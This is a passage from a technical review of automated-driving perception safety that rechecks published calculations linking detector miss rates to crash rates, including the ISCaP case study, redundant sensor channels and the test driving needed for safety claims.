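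Such results depend on how closely the modeled errors match real perception errors. These models do not simulate false alarms, do not account for weather, and cannot represent an object that is hard to detect at every distance. The nuScenes labels are also too infrequent to capture detection gaps shorter than half a second. Piazzoni and colleagues call an error model valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with the real perception system. Checking this for a model built from real data would require driving a real vehicle. Comparing the distributions of modeled and real errors is easier but, in their view, less convincing.

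Runs without a crash are also weak evidence of safety. Zero failures in 500 runs are compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%, and ordinary simulation would need millions of runs to observe failures with a probability of one in a million. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reports that Innes and Ramamoorthy used importance sampling to reduce this number in an emergency-braking scenario. The simulator produces dangerous sequences of errors more often than they really occur and gives each resulting crash a lower weight to compensate. If a sequence appears a thousand times too often, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

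According to *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), Innes and Ramamoorthy also argued that photorealistic images may be unnecessary as long as the errors have the right characteristics and probabilities. This condition is hard to meet for rare failures because the weights depend on the probability of long, unusual sequences of errors, the part of the error model with the least data behind it.

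The choice of outcome also matters. In a closed-loop test over 155 routes, Pham Cong and colleagues counted missed episodes of required braking separately from preventable collisions. The test varied only the braking, and the steering did not respond to other road users. They say the test describes braking behaviour, not driving safety.

### From impact speed to injury

Oboril and colleagues treat severity as a threshold. A collision with a speed difference above 30 km/h counts as severe, and one below it does not. This makes an impact at 31 km/h as bad as one at 100. An injury-risk curve is more informative. Researchers collect crashes with known impact speeds and injuries, and fit a curve for the probability of a given injury at each speed. A common choice is the logistic curve:

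P(injury | v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁v))

where v is the speed and the data determine b₀ and b₁. Pedestrians and car occupants need separate curves, as do deaths and serious injuries.

For example, an invented curve for the probability that a struck pedestrian dies might have b₀ = −7 and b₁ = 0.09 per km/h. At 50 km/h the exponent is −(−7 + 4.5) = 2.5, and the probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^2.5) = 7.6%. If the vehicle detects the pedestrian half a second before impact, as Apollo did, and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it has 6.9 metres left and hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h, where the probability is 1.7%. The late detection did not prevent the collision, but it reduced the probability of death by more than three quarters. In practice, computing time and the build-up of brake pressure would use up part of that half second.

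An analyst has to average the risk over all impact speeds rather than look up the risk at the average speed. If half the impacts happen at 20 km/h and half at 80, the average speed is 50 km/h, but the average probability of death on this curve is 28%, because nearly all the deaths come from the fast impacts. A perception system that fails rarely but completely can therefore cause more deaths than one that is often slightly late, even if it causes fewer collisions.

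The speed on the horizontal axis also needs a definition. Crash researchers often use delta-v, the change in a vehicle's own speed during the impact. If a car hits a stationary car of equal weight at 60 km/h and the two stay together, each has a delta-v of 30 km/h. Oboril and colleagues use the same term for the speed difference between the two vehicles, which is 60 km/h in this example. Confusing the two quantities when reading a risk curve can make the speed wrong by a factor of two, and the risk wrong by much more.

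Popov and colleagues use a simpler rule in their 2025 model, classifying every accident above 15 m/s (54 km/h) as serious and every slower one as minor. The threshold refers to the vehicle's driving speed, not its impact speed, and the rule covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles. If extended to pedestrians, it would classify a death at 50 km/h as minor.

Yu and colleagues limit position errors by impact severity. They consider a vehicle at 130 km/h behind one at 80 km/h and accept a speed difference of up to 50 km/h at impact. In their simulation, the permissible position error is then 17 metres. The square-root relation between missing distance and impact speed gives about the same result, since a vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 17 metres more to avoid a collision hits at √(2 × 6 × 17) = 14.3 m/s, or 51 km/h. But that is a severe collision by the motorway model's threshold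 of 30 km/h. A 30 km/h limit would reduce the permissible error to just under 6 metres.

### Requirements for each distance

For missed objects, Yu and colleagues derive the detector's requirement from a target for the whole vehicle of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ accidents an hour. They take pairs of vehicles from HighD and simulate hard braking by the lead vehicle, which the following vehicle cannot detect for a set time. The exposure for each distance band is the share of situations that end in a collision. This method improves on the motorway model because it accounts for how long the miss lasts.

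For misses lasting one second, Yu and colleagues allow 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour within 25 metres, 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ between 25 and 50 metres, and 1.6 × 10⁻³ between 175 and 200 metres. A developer can therefore tolerate about 300 times as many misses in the farthest band as in the nearest. This split minimises test driving. The formula also has factors for severity and for the probability that nobody can control the situation, but the example effectively sets both to one by applying the vehicle's target unchanged. The example also leaves out false alarms, although they criticise the motorway model for doing the same.

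They then try to show that a tracker meets the limit of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour. They generated 1,000 sets of detector errors, ran the tracker with each set on 5,793 frames (less than ten minutes of driving), and report that it missed 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ of the frames. Their counts (65 runs with one missed frame and 12 with two) give a share of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Both figures are larger than 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, and they are shares of frames, not misses per hour. At ten frames a second, even the lower share means about one missed frame every two hours, while the limit allows one miss in 170,000 hours.

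## A published calculation checked step by step

The Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) derives a crash bound from frame errors in one calculation, with published numbers for nearly every step. Salay and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as a template for the linking argument, which they found missing from existing safety cases. An earlier template by Bloomfield and colleagues includes sample claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector identifies traffic lights correctly in 87% of images, but it does not explain how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

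### How the template divides the risk

The top claim in ISCaP is an upper limit on the probability that a randomly chosen state of the vehicle is a crash caused by a perception error. A state lasts one frame, so an hour of driving at ten frames a second has 36,000 states. The claim assumes that all other components work as designed.

The analyst first splits the limit among the hazards from the vehicle's hazard analysis and adds a residual term for crashes that no listed hazard covers:

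γ_total = γ_residual + γ_1 + γ_2 + …

Every γ is an upper limit. If two hazards overlap, the analyst turns the overlap into a hazard of its own, so that no crash counts twice. The limit for each hazard is the product given earlier for a hazardous misperception pattern, with an upper limit in place of each factor:

γ_hazard = γ_exposure × γ_pattern × γ_crash

The exposure is the share of states that complete a scenario of the relevant type, such as an approach to a stopped car. The analyst must also show that perception errors outside the pattern cannot cause a crash in this scenario.

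The pattern limit is in turn a weighted sum over conditions such as rain, darkness or crowding:

γ_pattern = Σ_j (share of condition j) × (pattern limit in condition j)

The last step is the linking expression, a formula for calculating the probability of the pattern from the single-frame error rate. This formula may differ between conditions. In an example from Salay and colleagues, position errors caused by rain can be independent from frame to frame, while a car with an awkwardly reflective surface causes the same error every time.

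Each step is a mathematical deduction, and only the evidence for the inputs generalises from samples. A reviewer who doubts the result can therefore trace the doubt to a particular input. This structure also means that the developer has to remeasure only the single-frame error rates after retraining.

### Braking for a stopped car

The case study applies the template to PointPillars, the lidar detector from the motorway example. It assumes the conditions of the KITTI recordings, which were made in a small city in summer, in daylight and clear weather. The vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h (11.11 m/s). It brakes at 2.01 m/s² for comfort and at 2.86 m/s² in an emergency, which is weak compared with the 8 m/s² in earlier examples.

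The scenario begins where comfortable braking would stop the vehicle 4 metres behind the stopped car:

11.11² / (2 × 2.01) + 4 = 34.7 m

Braking from there takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. If the planner loses track of the car during this time, the vehicle stops braking and accelerates. Salay and colleagues find that the shortest interruption that makes a crash unavoidable lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the car. We can check this from the vehicle's speed at that point, which is 7.9 m/s. After 0.48 seconds of acceleration at 3.02 m/s², it is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, almost exactly the distance it needs for an emergency stop.

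An interruption of 0.48 seconds lasts five frames. The tracker drops the car only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash requires at least 14. The pattern is therefore any approach with at least 14 misses, consecutive or not, in at most 55 frames.

For the miss rate, Salay and colleagues used KITTI frames with a car ahead. PointPillars missed that car in 5.2% of 1,479 normal frames and in 4.5% of 67 crowded ones, which have more than ten objects within 40 metres. They then added a 99% margin for sampling error:

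limit = m + 2.58 × √(m(1 − m) / N)

where m is the measured miss rate and N the number of frames. This gives 0.067 for normal frames and 0.110 for crowded ones. Assuming independent frames, they use the binomial tail introduced earlier as the linking expression. The probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is then 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for normal frames and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones. Crowded scenes make up 3.5% of the data, or at most 4.3% with a margin, and normal scenes at most 97.3%:

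0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³ = 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach

The case study assumes that every approach with the pattern ends in a crash, and that the vehicle meets a stopped car every 500 metres. It covers 1.11 metres per state, so the exposure is 1.11 / 500 = 0.0022, and

1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

The calculation can be reproduced despite two misprints. The first version of the binomial sum starts at one miss instead of 14, which would put the probability for normal frames at 98%. The definition of the frame-level metric counts the frames without the error instead of the frames with it. The published values come from the correct formulas.

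### The unit of the result

The recalculations from here on use the paper's inputs but do not appear in the paper.

The final figure of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ is a probability per state. Per hour it is

2.2 × 10⁻⁷ × 36,000 = 0.0079

or one crash in 126 hours. A second route gives the same answer: at 40 km/h the vehicle makes 80 approaches an hour, and 80 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.0080. A reader who took 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for an hourly rate would conclude that the vehicle crashes once in 4.5 million hours, which is within the target range of Oboril and colleagues. In fact the bound is about 8,000 times too high for even the lower end of that range, one collision in a million hours.

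But one crash in 126 hours is a deliberately pessimistic bound. The same formula gives 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one crash in 21,000 hours, when the measured miss rates are used instead of their upper limits. The margins for sampling error raise the calculated crash rate by a factor of 170.

Counting scattered misses makes the bound even more cautious, because the tracker loses the car only after nine misses in a row. If misses are independent, the probability of nine in a row is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per approach, even at the upper-limit miss rates, which is 1/18,000 of the published bound. This extra margin disappears if misses come in long runs.

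Salay and colleagues also call the assumption of one stopped car every 500 metres conservative, but give no traffic data to support it. In a queue, a vehicle can come up behind a stopped car every few metres, although at lower speed.

### Three misses in 67 frames

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the bound, even though the detector missed the car slightly less often in them than in normal scenes. Their share is high because there are so few of them, which makes the margin for sampling error large.

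The margin is still too small. Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation, which they consider adequate for more than 30 frames, but its accuracy depends on the number of misses, and there were only three. If the true miss rate were 0.110, a sample of 67 frames would contain three or fewer misses 5.4% of the time, whereas for a limit of this kind that probability should be 0.5%.

An exact binomial interval avoids the approximation. Its upper limit is 0.154, the miss rate at which the probability of three or fewer misses in 67 frames is exactly 0.5%. At that rate, the probability of 14 misses in 55 frames is 0.037. The bound rises to 1.6 × 10⁻³ per approach, which is 16 times the published value, or one crash in eight hours. If some of the 67 frames show the same car, the limit should be even higher.

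Treating all frames as one group lowers the bound. The detector missed 80 cars in 1,546 frames, which gives a limit of 0.066 and a bound of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. A developer who never looked at crowded scenes separately would report a bound ten times lower for the same detector and recordings. The better way to lower the bound is to record more crowded scenes.

### Cars that the detector almost never finds

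The independence assumption matters more than the sample size. Salay and colleagues accept it for typical cars. They write that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too, so such cars need their own linking expression. The template allows this, but the case study uses the same expression for all cars.

Suppose that 1% of stopped cars are hard to detect, as in the earlier example of easy and hard objects, and that the detector misses each of them in 90% of frames. It misses such a car in about 50 of the 55 frames in an approach, so the approach is practically certain to contain the pattern. These cars add 0.01 to the bound per approach, which raises it about a hundredfold, to one crash in 1.2 hours.

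The test on KITTI would not have revealed them. They would account for about 13 of the 77 misses in normal frames, and the reported miss rate would be the same.

The 1% is invented, but we can calculate how small the share of hard cars must be for the argument to hold. One in 10,000 is enough to double the published bound. To meet a target of one crash in a million hours, with 80 approaches an hour, the share must be below one in 80 million, even if nothing else causes a crash.

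An analyst who is unwilling to assume anything about dependence can use Markov's inequality. It follows from the average alone, since the number of misses cannot reach 14 very often if its average is low:

P(at least 14 misses in 55 frames) ≤ 55 × p / 14

This gives 0.26 for normal frames and 0.43 for crowded ones, with a weighted average of 0.27. Single-frame miss rates alone therefore can't rule out a crash in about a quarter of the vehicle's approaches.

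| Calculation | Bound per approach | Time between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Measured miss rates, no margin | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 21,000 hours |
| All frames in one group | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,200 hours |
| As published | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 126 hours |
| Exact interval for crowded frames | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 8 hours |
| 1% of cars missed in 90% of frames | 0.010 | 1.2 hours |
| No assumption about dependence | 0.27 | 3 minutes |

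### Crashes outside the calculation

The requirement of 14 misses assumes that the tracker already has the car when braking should begin. If the detector has not found it by then, there is no track to keep alive for nine frames. The vehicle continues at 11.11 m/s from a distance of 34.7 metres and needs 21.6 metres for an emergency stop, so it can no longer avoid the car after

(34.7 − 21.6) / 11.11 = 1.18 s

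or about 12 missed frames. Twelve misses do not satisfy the pattern, which contradicts the claim that crashes without it have a probability of practically zero. Changing the threshold from 14 to 12 and leaving everything else as it is raises the published bound almost ninefold. If misses were truly independent, 12 in a row at the start would almost never happen, but a car that is hard to detect is likely to cause exactly this.

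The case study also leaves out other perception errors that could interrupt braking, such as placing the stopped car in the next lane or reporting that it is moving. Salay and colleagues mention both errors but assume that whenever the detector finds the car, everything else it reports about the car is correct.

All remaining hazards belong in the residual term, to which the case study gives no value. Its final line is

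γ_total = γ_residual + 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

so it sets no limit on the crashes that PointPillars could cause. Salay and colleagues suggest a possible basis for the missing number. A list of pre-crash scenarios from the US road safety agency NHTSA covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles, which leaves 0.6%. They note that this assumes the data on human crashes also apply to automated vehicles.

Even then, 0.6% is a share of crashes, so the analyst would have to multiply it by a crash rate before adding it to a probability per state. It would also apply only after the analyst had worked through every perception-related scenario on the list, and the case study covers only one.

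### Later work

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) refines the template's braking scenario. The vehicle starts at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and brakes at 1 m/s² for comfort or 8 m/s² in an emergency. The shortest interruption that can cause a crash is 1.97 seconds, four times as long as in the original case. The number of tolerable misses therefore depends on the vehicle and how it brakes, so a developer cannot reuse a number calculated for a different vehicle or way of braking.

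The paper also sorts crashes into the four severity classes of ISO 26262 instead of treating them as a single category. Interruptions of up to 2.29 seconds in total can cause only impacts in the lowest class, at no more than 5.3 m/s. Impacts in the highest class, above 10.3 m/s, require interruptions totalling more than 3.57 seconds. The timing of the interruptions also matters. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, but a single interruption at the worst moment can cause the same impact in only 2.39 seconds.

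*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies the template to a camera detector, YOLOv5x6, on images from the BDD100K dataset. It sorts the driving conditions into ten groups, excludes the two in which the detector was unreliable, and reports an error rate of 0.23 for the other eight. Multiplying this rate by the same exposure of 0.0022 gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is again a probability per state and amounts to 18 crashes an hour.

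The paper describes the same tracker and the same 14 misses, but it shows no conversion from a per-frame miss rate to a per-approach rate and enters the per-frame rate directly into the product. Adding the conversion would make the result worse, because at a miss rate of 0.23, the probability of 14 misses in 55 independent frames is about 0.4. The paper also defines the residual as the allowed risk minus the calculated risk, which a human expert then judges to be acceptable or not. This subtraction gives the amount of risk that unlisted hazards are allowed to contribute, but doesn't measure how much they actually contribute.

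In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) makes a similar calculation for an aircraft camera that warns pilots of no-entry signs during taxiing. The system evaluates 12 images and reports a sign if it detects one in at least six. It must not fail in more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. Pai uses a binomial tail to derive a maximum miss rate of 0.124 per image and sets the requirement at 0.1.

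Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, and concludes that the binomial model may be used to set requirements but not to verify them. Setting them this way is also risky, because a detector that misses one sign in ten in every image and finds the others in every image meets the required miss rate of 0.1 per image but fails 500 times as often as allowed. A separate requirement on whole signs guards against this, and Pai wants it tested with realistic, dependent images.

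### A checklist for reviewers

These checks apply to any calculation that derives a crash rate from detector tests:

- Find out whether the result is per frame, per approach, per kilometre or per hour. Convert it to an hourly rate by two different routes and see whether they agree.
- List every factor that rests on an assumption instead of data, and recalculate with each one ten times larger. A factor already set to one needs no such test.
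- Look for a crash that the error pattern does not include, beginning with objects that never had a track.
- Ask how many errors, and how many different objects, lie behind each miss rate. With fewer than about ten errors, use an exact interval.
- Check that the conditions cover all driving in the ODD and that their weights add up to at least one.
- Assume that the detector almost never finds a small share of objects. Divide the target crash rate per hour by the number of approaches per hour to see how large that share may be, and ask for evidence that it is smaller.
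- Require a number for the residual term, in the same unit as the rest of the sum.
- Confirm that the tracker, planner and brakes in the calculation are the versions in the vehicle.

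## Combining sensors: when error rates may be multiplied

The lidar detector in the ISCaP calculation works alone, but most automated vehicles also have cameras and radar. A developer can feed all the sensor data into one network, or build separate perception software for each group of sensors. Engineers call each path from sensors to detected objects a channel. If each of two channels misses one lorry in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same lorry once in a million encounters.

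*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a sample claim in which two cameras with different detection algorithms each miss 15% of vehicles, so together they miss 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. According to the template, this figure depends on conditions such as weather and time of day, and the claim requires test results that demonstrate independence. Without independence, the joint miss rate could be anything up to 15%.

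### Mobileye's argument

Mobileye bases much of its safety argument on this multiplication. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for safety-critical sensing mistakes. Testing this directly would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving. They propose three subsystems instead, each developed independently and based on a different technology. The vehicle treats a situation as safe if at least two of the three judge it safe. If each subsystem overlooks a danger with a probability of at most p, and reports a non-existent danger with a probability of at most p, then

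P(wrong decision) ≤ 6 × c × p²

The factor is six because there are three pairs of subsystems and each pair can fail in two ways. The constant c limits how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would if they were independent. With c = 1 and p = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The paper concludes that about 10⁵ test examples are enough, instead of 10⁹.

It gives no value for c, but argues from physics that c should be small. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar in different ways: a camera tends to miss objects, while lidar may report objects that aren't there because particles in the air reflect its light.

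These are good reasons to expect some independence, but they only cover causes that someone has thought of. A black car at night is hard for a camera to see, and its paint also absorbs laser light. Channels may also share a clock, a map or training labels. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, an undated presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, describes automatic labelling with a large offline model and a powerful sensor such as a 360-degree lidar. Two channels trained on the same automatic labels may both learn to ignore whatever the labelling misses.

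Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, describes a system with two channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. Each can drive the vehicle by itself and fails dangerously once in 10⁴ hours. Weast multiplies the two figures to get 10⁸ hours, ten times the target of 10⁷, and calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver. The factor is 2,000 if calculated from Weast's own figure of 50,000 hours between injury accidents for human drivers.

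The human figure is also uncertain. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, a republished Mobileye essay, derives it from 3.2 trillion miles driven in the US each year, 6 million injury accidents and an assumed average speed of 10 mph. At 30 mph, the speed Weast uses to calculate test distances, the figure would be about 18,000 hours per injury accident.

On its website, Mobileye likewise states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities. The practical benefit is that each subsystem needs less testing. Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy* says that validating a subsystem can take tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. This is correct for a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, since 30,000 hours without a failure support that rate at 95% confidence.

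*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls a high mean time between failures critical but not sufficient, and adds a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk. This requirement does not change how the channels' failure rates combine.

### Why hourly rates do not simply multiply

Multiplying 10⁴ hours by 10⁴ hours gives 10⁸ square hours, which is not a time between failures. Two channels fail together only if one fails while the other is still failing, so the result depends on how long failures last. If the channels are independent and their failures are short compared with the time between them,

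joint failure rate = λ_A × λ_B × (τ_A + τ_B)

where λ_A and λ_B are the hourly failure rates, and τ_A and τ_B are the average durations in hours. For two channels that each fail once in 10⁴ hours, the results are as follows.

| Duration of each failure | Possible example | Hours between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | brief loss of an object | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 30 minutes | dirt on a lens | 10⁸ |
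| 100 hours | misaligned sensor that nobody notices | 5 × 10⁵ |

Weast's figure is correct only if the two durations add up to one hour. For missed objects, it is simpler to multiply the probabilities per encounter. With 20 relevant encounters an hour, each channel fails in 5 × 10⁻⁶ of them. If the channels fail independently, both fail in 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of encounters, or once in 2 billion hours. Weast's multiplication therefore overstates how often both channels fail when failures are brief, provided they are independent.

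### Failures with a shared cause

Reliability engineers often describe dependence with a beta factor. Beta (β) is the share of one channel's failures that have a cause which also makes the other channel fail. For two channels with the same failure rate λ,

joint failure rate ≈ β × λ + (rate of independent failures that happen to overlap)

The first term sets a floor. If each channel fails once in 10⁴ hours and 1% of the failures are shared, then

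0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

The channels fail together about once in 10⁶ hours, a hundred times as often as Weast calculates. Weast considers a rate of once in 10⁶ hours and points out that a fleet of a million such vehicles would have an accident every hour, which society might not accept.

The floor also reduces the benefit of improving the channels. Halving both failure rates cuts the joint rate to a quarter if the failures are independent, but only to a half if shared causes dominate and β stays the same. In that case, a developer may gain more by removing one shared cause than by improving both channels.

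In the 2017 formula, the same dependence appears as a large value of c. If p is 10⁻⁵ and any two subsystems share 1% of their failures, c is 0.01 / 10⁻⁵ = 1,000, and the bound rises from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁻⁷. For the same shared percentage, c grows as each subsystem's failures become rarer, so treating c as a small constant is not safe.

### What it costs to prove independence

To support a joint rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour with two channels at 10⁻⁴, the developer has to show that β is below 10⁻⁴. Suppose the developer records every failure of one channel and checks whether the other failed at the same time. If none of n failures is shared, the 95% upper limit on β is about 3 / n, so

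n = 3 / 10⁻⁴ = 30,000 failures

At one failure in 10⁴ hours, collecting 3 × 10⁴ failures of one channel takes 3 × 10⁸ hours. Testing the joint rate directly also takes 3 / 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸ hours, provided no joint failure occurs. The two-channel design does not reduce testing, because checking that the channels fail independently takes as much data as testing the joint rate.

Testing each channel separately provides no information about β, because nobody records what the other channel does when one fails. Running both together for 30,000 hours would help only a little, because each channel would fail only about three times. Even if none of those failures were shared, β could still be as high as 63%.

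Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, reach the same conclusion using the correlation ρ between the errors of two systems. If both have a small error probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ ρ × p + p²

so ρ plays nearly the same role as β. Their most favourable estimate for testing a single system is 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent systems would need only 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 raises this to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough to be harmless takes about as many frames as testing the whole system directly.

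A developer can collect shared failures faster by including less serious ones. If each channel briefly loses an object once an hour, each will have 30,000 such failures after 30,000 hours. These data can reveal shared causes and show that the channels are not independent. But a low β for brief losses does not show that β is low for dangerous failures, which may have different causes.

### Evidence that separate designs fail together

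Software engineers faced this problem long before automated vehicles. They hoped that independently written versions of a program would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran one million tests on 27 versions that students at two universities had written to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

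Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already explained how this can happen even if the programmers never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. If θ is the probability that a newly written version fails on a given input, then for two versions

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all inputs and Var is the variance. Suppose each version fails in 10% of cases on the hardest 1% of inputs and never on the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.001, and multiplication predicts that both versions fail on one input in a million. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000. This is the same mechanism that made misses cluster over time, except that the hard object now defeats two channels instead of two frames.

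Gottschalk and colleagues measured the effect in neural networks that classify small images. They trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters and on photographs of animals and machines, and recorded how strongly their errors correlated.

| Training of the two networks | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same images | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate sets of images | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

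Changing the network design or the starting weights made almost no difference. With separate training images, each letter network was wrong about 10% of the time. At a correlation of 0.58, two networks are both wrong on about 6% of letters, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

They also trained pairs of networks with a penalty for making the same mistakes. A strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy on letters fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, reducing the correlation to about 0.5 and raising the combined pair's accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point.

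Different views of the same object helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. All five were still wrong on about 3% of digits, which would have been extremely rare if their errors were independent. If two vehicle channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours had a correlation of 0.25, they would fail together about once in 40,000 hours.

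That number is only an illustration. The networks in these experiments made mistakes on roughly 10% to 35% of images, and the correlation between very rare failures could be higher or lower. Five angles on a digit are also less diverse than a camera and a radar, which measure different physical properties. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their results do not directly apply to such sensors. Still, the experiments show that two networks cannot be assumed independent merely because they have different designs, training data or inputs. In their review of ways to reduce test driving, Betschinske and colleagues also treat the benefit of redundancy as dependent on how independent the channels actually are.

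### Fewer misses, more false alarms

With two channels, error rates can be multiplied for only one kind of error, either misses or false alarms. If the vehicle brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it, but it brakes for a false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both channels report an obstacle, false alarms cause braking only when they coincide, but a miss by either channel prevents braking.

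Weast multiplies the miss rates and treats false alarms as a matter of comfort, as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. In the 2017 paper, false alarms count as dangerous when the vehicle is driving fast with another car behind it. Suppose each channel causes one unnecessary hard braking in 10⁴ hours and, as in the earlier threshold example, one in a thousand of these ends in a severe crash. The vehicle then brakes hard without cause once in 5,000 hours, and this causes a severe crash once in 5 million hours, 20 times as often as the rate of once in 10⁸ hours that Weast calculates for misses.

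With three or more channels, the developer can require a minimum number to agree. For n independent channels with miss probability p, a rule that needs at least k detections misses an object with probability

P(miss) = Σ_{j=n−k+1}^{n} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j)

This is the binomial tail used earlier for frames, now applied to channels. For false alarms, the sum starts at k, and the false-alarm probability replaces p. Dependent channels need another model, such as the beta-binomial. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites work by Berk, Straub and colleagues, who have applied both kinds of model to vehicle sensors.

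The table shows an invented example with three channels. Each misses 1% of objects and reports a false object in 1% of empty scenes. The correlation of 0.25 comes from the experiment with different views and is assumed to apply to both kinds of error.

| Channels that must agree | Misses, independent | Misses, correlation 0.25 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
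| 1 of 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.56% | 0.03% | 0.56% |
| 3 of 3 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

Accepting a detection from any channel gives the fewest misses, but dependence between channels does the most harm under this rule, increasing misses a thousandfold. A majority rule reduces both misses and false detections, but when errors are correlated, it is only about twice as good as a single channel.

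Majority voting works for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to brake, but three systems that each draw the lane in a different place have no majority. For such cases, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose a Primary-Guardian-Fallback arrangement. The primary system predicts the lane, the guardian checks whether the prediction is valid, and the fallback supplies another prediction if the guardian rejects the first.

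The final output can be wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail. If each fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the probability of a wrong output is at most 3ε², the same bound as for majority voting. But a guardian with the same blind spots as the primary will approve its mistakes.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue that separate channels are better than one network trained on all the sensor data. In their mathematical example, a single network stays at the error rate of one sensor for a long time during training, while separate training with a majority vote reaches an error of order ε². The example assumes that sensor errors are independent, so it isn't evidence that the errors of real sensors are.

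### Estimating misses without labels

Labelling enough data to find joint failures is expensive. Berk and colleagues have studied how to estimate sensor reliability without a reference truth, meaning labels or a better sensor that shows which objects were really there. The basic idea is to use one sensor to test another. Suppose a camera detects 980 objects and a radar detects 950, with 940 detected by both and no false alarms. The camera found 940 of the radar's 950 objects, so its estimated miss rate is 10 / 950, or 1.1%. The radar found 940 of the camera's 980, so its estimated miss rate is 40 / 980, or 4.1%. If the sensors are independent, both miss the same object in about 0.04% of cases.

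Suppose there were another 50 objects that neither sensor detected. The recorded counts would be the same, but the real joint miss rate would be 50 / 1,040, or 4.8%, more than a hundred times the estimate. With three or more sensors, an analyst can fit a model that allows for dependence, using the counts of objects detected by one sensor, by two, and so on. The analyst still has to use the model to estimate how many objects every sensor missed, and the beta-binomial and easy-and-hard models can give very different estimates.

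## How much test data the claim needs

A vehicle that has driven 10,000 hours without a severe crash may be very safe or merely lucky. The lower the crash rate a developer claims, the longer the vehicle has to drive before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A short formula gives the required driving time. Most methods for reducing that time need other data or stronger assumptions.

### Driving without a failure

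Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate λ, independently of each other. The number of failures in a test of length T then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k failures) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

The probability of no failure at all is e^(−λT). Among vehicles that fail more often than the accepted rate A_H, those just above the limit are the most likely to get through the test by luck. The developer therefore makes the test long enough that such a vehicle would complete it without a failure with a probability of at most α:

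e^(−A_H × T) = α, so T = −ln(α) / A_H

This zero-failure rule appears in an annex to ISO 21448. The confidence level is 1 − α. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 3.0, so the vehicle has to drive three times the accepted interval between failures without a failure. For the German motorway baseline of one severe crash in 1.3 × 10⁵ hours, that is 389,000 hours, or a little over five months for 100 vehicles driving continuously. For the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour, it is 30 million hours, or 34 years for the same fleet.

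The Poisson formula also gives the length of a test that permits one failure.

| Confidence | Failures permitted | T × A_H | One severe crash in 1.3 × 10⁵ hours | 10⁻⁷ an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
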